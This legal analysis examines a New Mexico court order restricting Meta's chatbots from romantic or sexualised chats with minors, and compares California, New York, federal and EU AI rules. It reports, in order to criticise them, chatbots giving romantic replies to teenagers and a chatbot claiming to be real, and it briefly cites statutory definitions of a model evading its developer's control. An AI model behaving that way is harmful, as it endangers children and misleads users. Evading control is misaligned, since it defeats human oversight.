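Biedscheid explains his reasoning on chatbots in only three paragraphs. Meta had argued at length that teenagers work to get around its safety tools, yet the judge wrote that it "expressed exasperated surprise" that people were not using its chatbots as intended. He found it "not only foreseeable but reasonably expected" that users would misuse chatbots in ways that harm themselves or others. That reasoning undercuts Meta's 2025 complaint that The Wall Street Journal's testers had manipulated its products.

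The First Judicial District Court then ordered Meta to "prohibit and prevent" users under 18 in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots, and adults there from using a chatbot to simulate or discuss such an interaction with someone under 18. Meta's head of child safety policy had objected in 2024 to romantic characters under 18, but safety staff had been unable to secure a restriction on them before the court imposed one.

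### How far the order reaches

The word "romantic" makes the order much stricter than the leaked rules, because Meta could not comply by forbidding descriptions of sex while still allowing affection.

"Prevent" is also a strict standard, because it refers to the result and makes no allowance for a failure rate. Instagram had 195,453 monthly users aged 13 to 17 in New Mexico in March 2024. Suppose one in ten of them had one chatbot conversation a month, and the chatbot gave a romantic reply in 0.1 per cent of those conversations. That would be about 20 romantic replies a month, each arguably a breach. A judge would probably be more lenient with a company that had a good testing programme than with one that had approved the replies, but the order does not state how many failures are tolerable.

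The breadth of the rule for adults is less helpful. Read literally, a ban on any chat that "discusses" a sexualised interaction with a minor could stop an abuse survivor from asking for advice, or a parent from asking how to respond to a daughter's first boyfriend. The judge surely did not intend this. A chatbot trained to avoid every such subject would fail people who need help, so Meta may need to ask him for clearer wording.

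The orders also leave a gap on WhatsApp. Biedscheid limited them to Facebook and Instagram because WhatsApp doesn't recommend people or content to teenagers. That is a sensible reason to leave out WhatsApp's messaging service, but Meta AI is also available in WhatsApp, and a chatbot can flirt with someone without a recommendation algorithm.

Meta also has to identify which users are minors. If it believes a user is under 18 but can't estimate a precise age, it must treat the person as a minor until they prove otherwise. The judge concluded that a federal law, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, prevented him from ordering Meta to collect personal data from children under 13, even to check their age. Children under 13, the subject of the most disturbing passages in the leaked rules, are therefore the hardest for Meta to identify.

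Peter Ormerod, a law professor at Villanova University, says in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) that Meta could use internet addresses to tell who is in New Mexico, and that this works reasonably well.

### Free speech and the appeal

Meta's lawyers had compared its platforms to a polluting factory, arguing that a court can make the owner stop the pollution but can't close the factory or interfere with what it produces. Biedscheid accepted the comparison, treating the content on the platforms as the product and the harm to children as the pollution. He therefore refused to order changes to recommendation algorithms, infinite scroll or autoplay, partly because these features determine how content reaches users and ordering changes to them could raise problems under Section 230 and the First Amendment.

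The chatbot order does not fit this comparison well, because it directly restricts romantic replies, which are the factory's product. The judge does not discuss Section 230 or the First Amendment in his paragraphs on chatbots.

Section 230 looks like a weak defence for Meta, because it protects companies from liability for information that somebody else provides, and Meta's own model produces the chatbot's words. This legal point matches Evelyn Douek's distinction between hosting speech and producing it. The First Amendment is a better ground for appeal, at least against the rule for adults, who have a stronger claim to receive lawful fiction and advice. It would be harder to persuade a court that a company has a right to let its chatbot engage a 14-year-old in romantic conversation.

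Meta said immediately that it would appeal. Its obligations last five years, but that period pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond to guarantee payment. Huamani and Schuettler reported that the company had no deadline for introducing the new measures. For now, teenagers in New Mexico may depend mainly on the changes Meta has made voluntarily.

If the order survives, the state will have to enforce it with little access to Meta's internal rules. The state had asked for a child safety monitor, paid by Meta, who could investigate the company's systems and receive confidential reports from employees. The monitor might have read the chatbot rulebook or heard from someone who objected to it. Biedscheid rejected the request because the state had been vague about what the monitor would measure and by what standard. Instead, Meta must file a public compliance report every June and December,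 and the state can ask for penalties if Meta doesn't comply.

The multistate settlement that Meta agreed to later that month did not extend a comparable ban to the rest of the country. That deal and a separate one with Texas are worth roughly $18 billion combined, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). The states' claims concerned features that encourage compulsive use. Raúl Torrez, New Mexico's attorney general, said he had hoped the settlement would include his state's "direct ban on romantic and sexualized AI chatbot interactions with minors", according to Gioino's *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* (2026). He was already drafting a state law on chatbots, which would also bind Meta's competitors and would not depend on a theory of public nuisance.

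### California's two laws

California's legislature addressed catastrophic AI risk and chatbots in separate laws, much as Meta did in separate policies. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, on catastrophic risk, on 29 September 2025 and SB 243, on companion chatbots, two weeks later. Both took effect on 1 January 2026.

California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. Meta's framework began as a voluntary promise made in Seoul, but the law now requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

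The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident, and the model must do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
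- evade the control of its developer or user.

Harm from companion chatbots falls outside this definition more clearly than it fell outside Meta's own criteria. The single-incident rule excludes injuries to many teenagers in separate chats, as it does in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. Even a single incident would not count unless the model's conduct was on the list, and the listed crimes do not include grooming or other sexual offences against children. The legislature had good reasons for a precise definition, since a company needs to know what it must report, but this one excludes harm that builds up slowly across separate incidents, however large the total.

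SB 53 also gives special whistleblower protection to employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Meta's 2026 framework closely follows the law's wording on what these employees can report. A child-safety specialist who objected to the passage on eight-year-olds would have had to rely instead on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of unlawful conduct.

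SB 243 covers AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many interactions. That describes Meta's characters well, and arguably the assistant too. Operators must tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a published protocol for conversations about suicide. If an operator knows a user is a minor, it must also remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

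California's new law on companion chatbots has a narrow rule on sexual content. The version Newsom signed requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from showing a known minor sexually explicit images or directly telling the minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct. It does not mention romance. A chatbot that followed Meta's leaked rules, which already barred describing sexual acts to a child, could therefore have declared its love to a 14-year-old and probably still complied with the law.

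Legislators had also passed a stronger bill, AB 1064, which would have kept companion chatbots from children unless the chatbot was not foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexually explicit interactions. Newsom vetoed it on the day he signed SB 243, arguing that such broad restrictions could lead to a total ban on minors' use of these tools. His concern was reasonable, because no developer can prove that a language model will never produce a given kind of answer. But a narrower ban on romantic role-play with minors would have avoided that problem, and Meta had already written one into its contractors' guidelines.

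### New York's version

New York has the same pair of laws. Its rules on AI companions took effect in November 2025. They require operators to have a protocol for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts, and to tell users that they are not talking to a human at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours during a long one. PPC Land notes that Maine has also passed a law requiring chatbots to disclose that they are not people.

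New York's reminders go to adults as well as minors, so they suit someone like Thongbue Wongbandue better than California's do. A similar rule in New Jersey might have given him another warning, though a periodic reminder does not stop a chatbot from claiming to be real a minute later. New York's law has no rule on romance with minors.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law on catastrophic AI risk, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, on the understanding that legislators would amend it to resemble SB 53 more closely. The version legislators passed that June defined a critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused through weapons of mass destruction or through serious crimes that an AI commits with little human involvement. Under either that threshold or SB 53's, the law does not cover a chatbot's conversation with a lonely teenager.

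Separate laws for companion chatbots and frontier developers are reasonable, because a companion law can cover a small company with a cheap model that a frontier law would miss, and Replika is as capable of hurting a teenager as Meta is. The weakness is that the catastrophic-risk laws make companies publish their policies and follow them, while the companion laws mostly require notices and protocols. Neither California nor New York required a company to publish what its chatbot may say to a child.

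### Could federal law override the states?

Congress can override state laws, and some of its members have tried. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and directing advisers to draft a federal law that would replace many of them.

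The order asked that the draft legislation leave state child-safety laws in place. Like the states and Meta, it separated child safety from catastrophic risk, but with the opposite effect. The laws on catastrophic risk are now more exposed than the weaker laws on companions. The exception applies only to the proposed legislation and does not stop the task force from challenging a child-safety law. An executive order can't repeal a state statute by itself, so the laws stand unless Congress replaces them or a court strikes them down.

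Neama Rahmani, a former federal prosecutor, told Huamani and Schuettler that child-safety rules need to be uniform and that differing state measures cause "all sorts of problems". For chatbots, whether a national rule would be better depends on what it contains. Meta could easily apply New Mexico's ban everywhere, since it says it already trains its assistant not to have romantic conversations with teens. But a federal law that replaced the state rules with a duty to display notices would protect teenagers less.

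### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers both subjects but treats them separately. Article 5 bans a short list of practices. One is an AI system that exploits people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, with the aim or effect of materially distorting their behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and the maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

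Meta brought its assistant to Europe in March 2025, so the ban was already in force there when the rulebook leaked. The ban avoids several of the obstacles in Meta's framework. The effect is enough, so a regulator does not need to find a criminal who misused the model or prove that Meta meant to exploit anyone. The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, also accept that harm can accumulate over time, a kind of harm that Meta's framework tended to exclude.

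Significant harm is still difficult to prove. A regulator would have to show that romantic conversations were likely to change teenagers' behaviour and seriously hurt them. One compliment to a child would probably not be enough. A pattern of replies that led a teenager to hide the relationship and withdraw from friends would make a stronger case. The ban is therefore easier to enforce if the regulator can examine many conversations, rather than a single leaked sentence.

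A different part of the Act covers the most capable general-purpose models. Their developers must assess and reduce "systemic risks", and a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to do so. The code lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation here means attempts to influence large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions, so an individual teenager's attachment to a chatbot fits that category poorly. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, which could include harm to children.

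Meta refused to sign, and Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, cited "legal uncertainties for model developers". The company must still comply with the Act, but it can choose another way to show that it does.

Meta's refusal to sign may have mattered more for disclosure than for the list of risks. Signatories agree to give the EU's AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk, including how they intend it to behave and which topics it should refuse. A regulator who received such a report could ask why romance with minors was not among those topics. The report would not have exposed the passages in 2025, because the duties on these models began only that August and developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

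The table treats each measure as if it had applied to Meta's chatbots while the passages were in use. The state laws appear as governors signed them in 2025, except for New Mexico's consumer protection law, which is older.

| Measure | Would it have forbidden the passages? | Would it have forced their disclosure? |
|---|---|---|
| FTC information order | No | Possibly, but only to the FTC |
| New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act | No, though it could penalise misleading claims about safety | Not the text, though hiding a known risk could bring penalties |
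| New Mexico court order | Yes in effect, for users in New Mexico on Facebook and Instagram | No; Meta reports on its compliance |
| California's SB 53 | No | No |
| California's SB 243 | Probably not | No |
| New York's AI companion law | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Possibly, if significant harm was reasonably likely | No |
| EU code of practice | No | Partly, to the AI Office, if Meta had signed |
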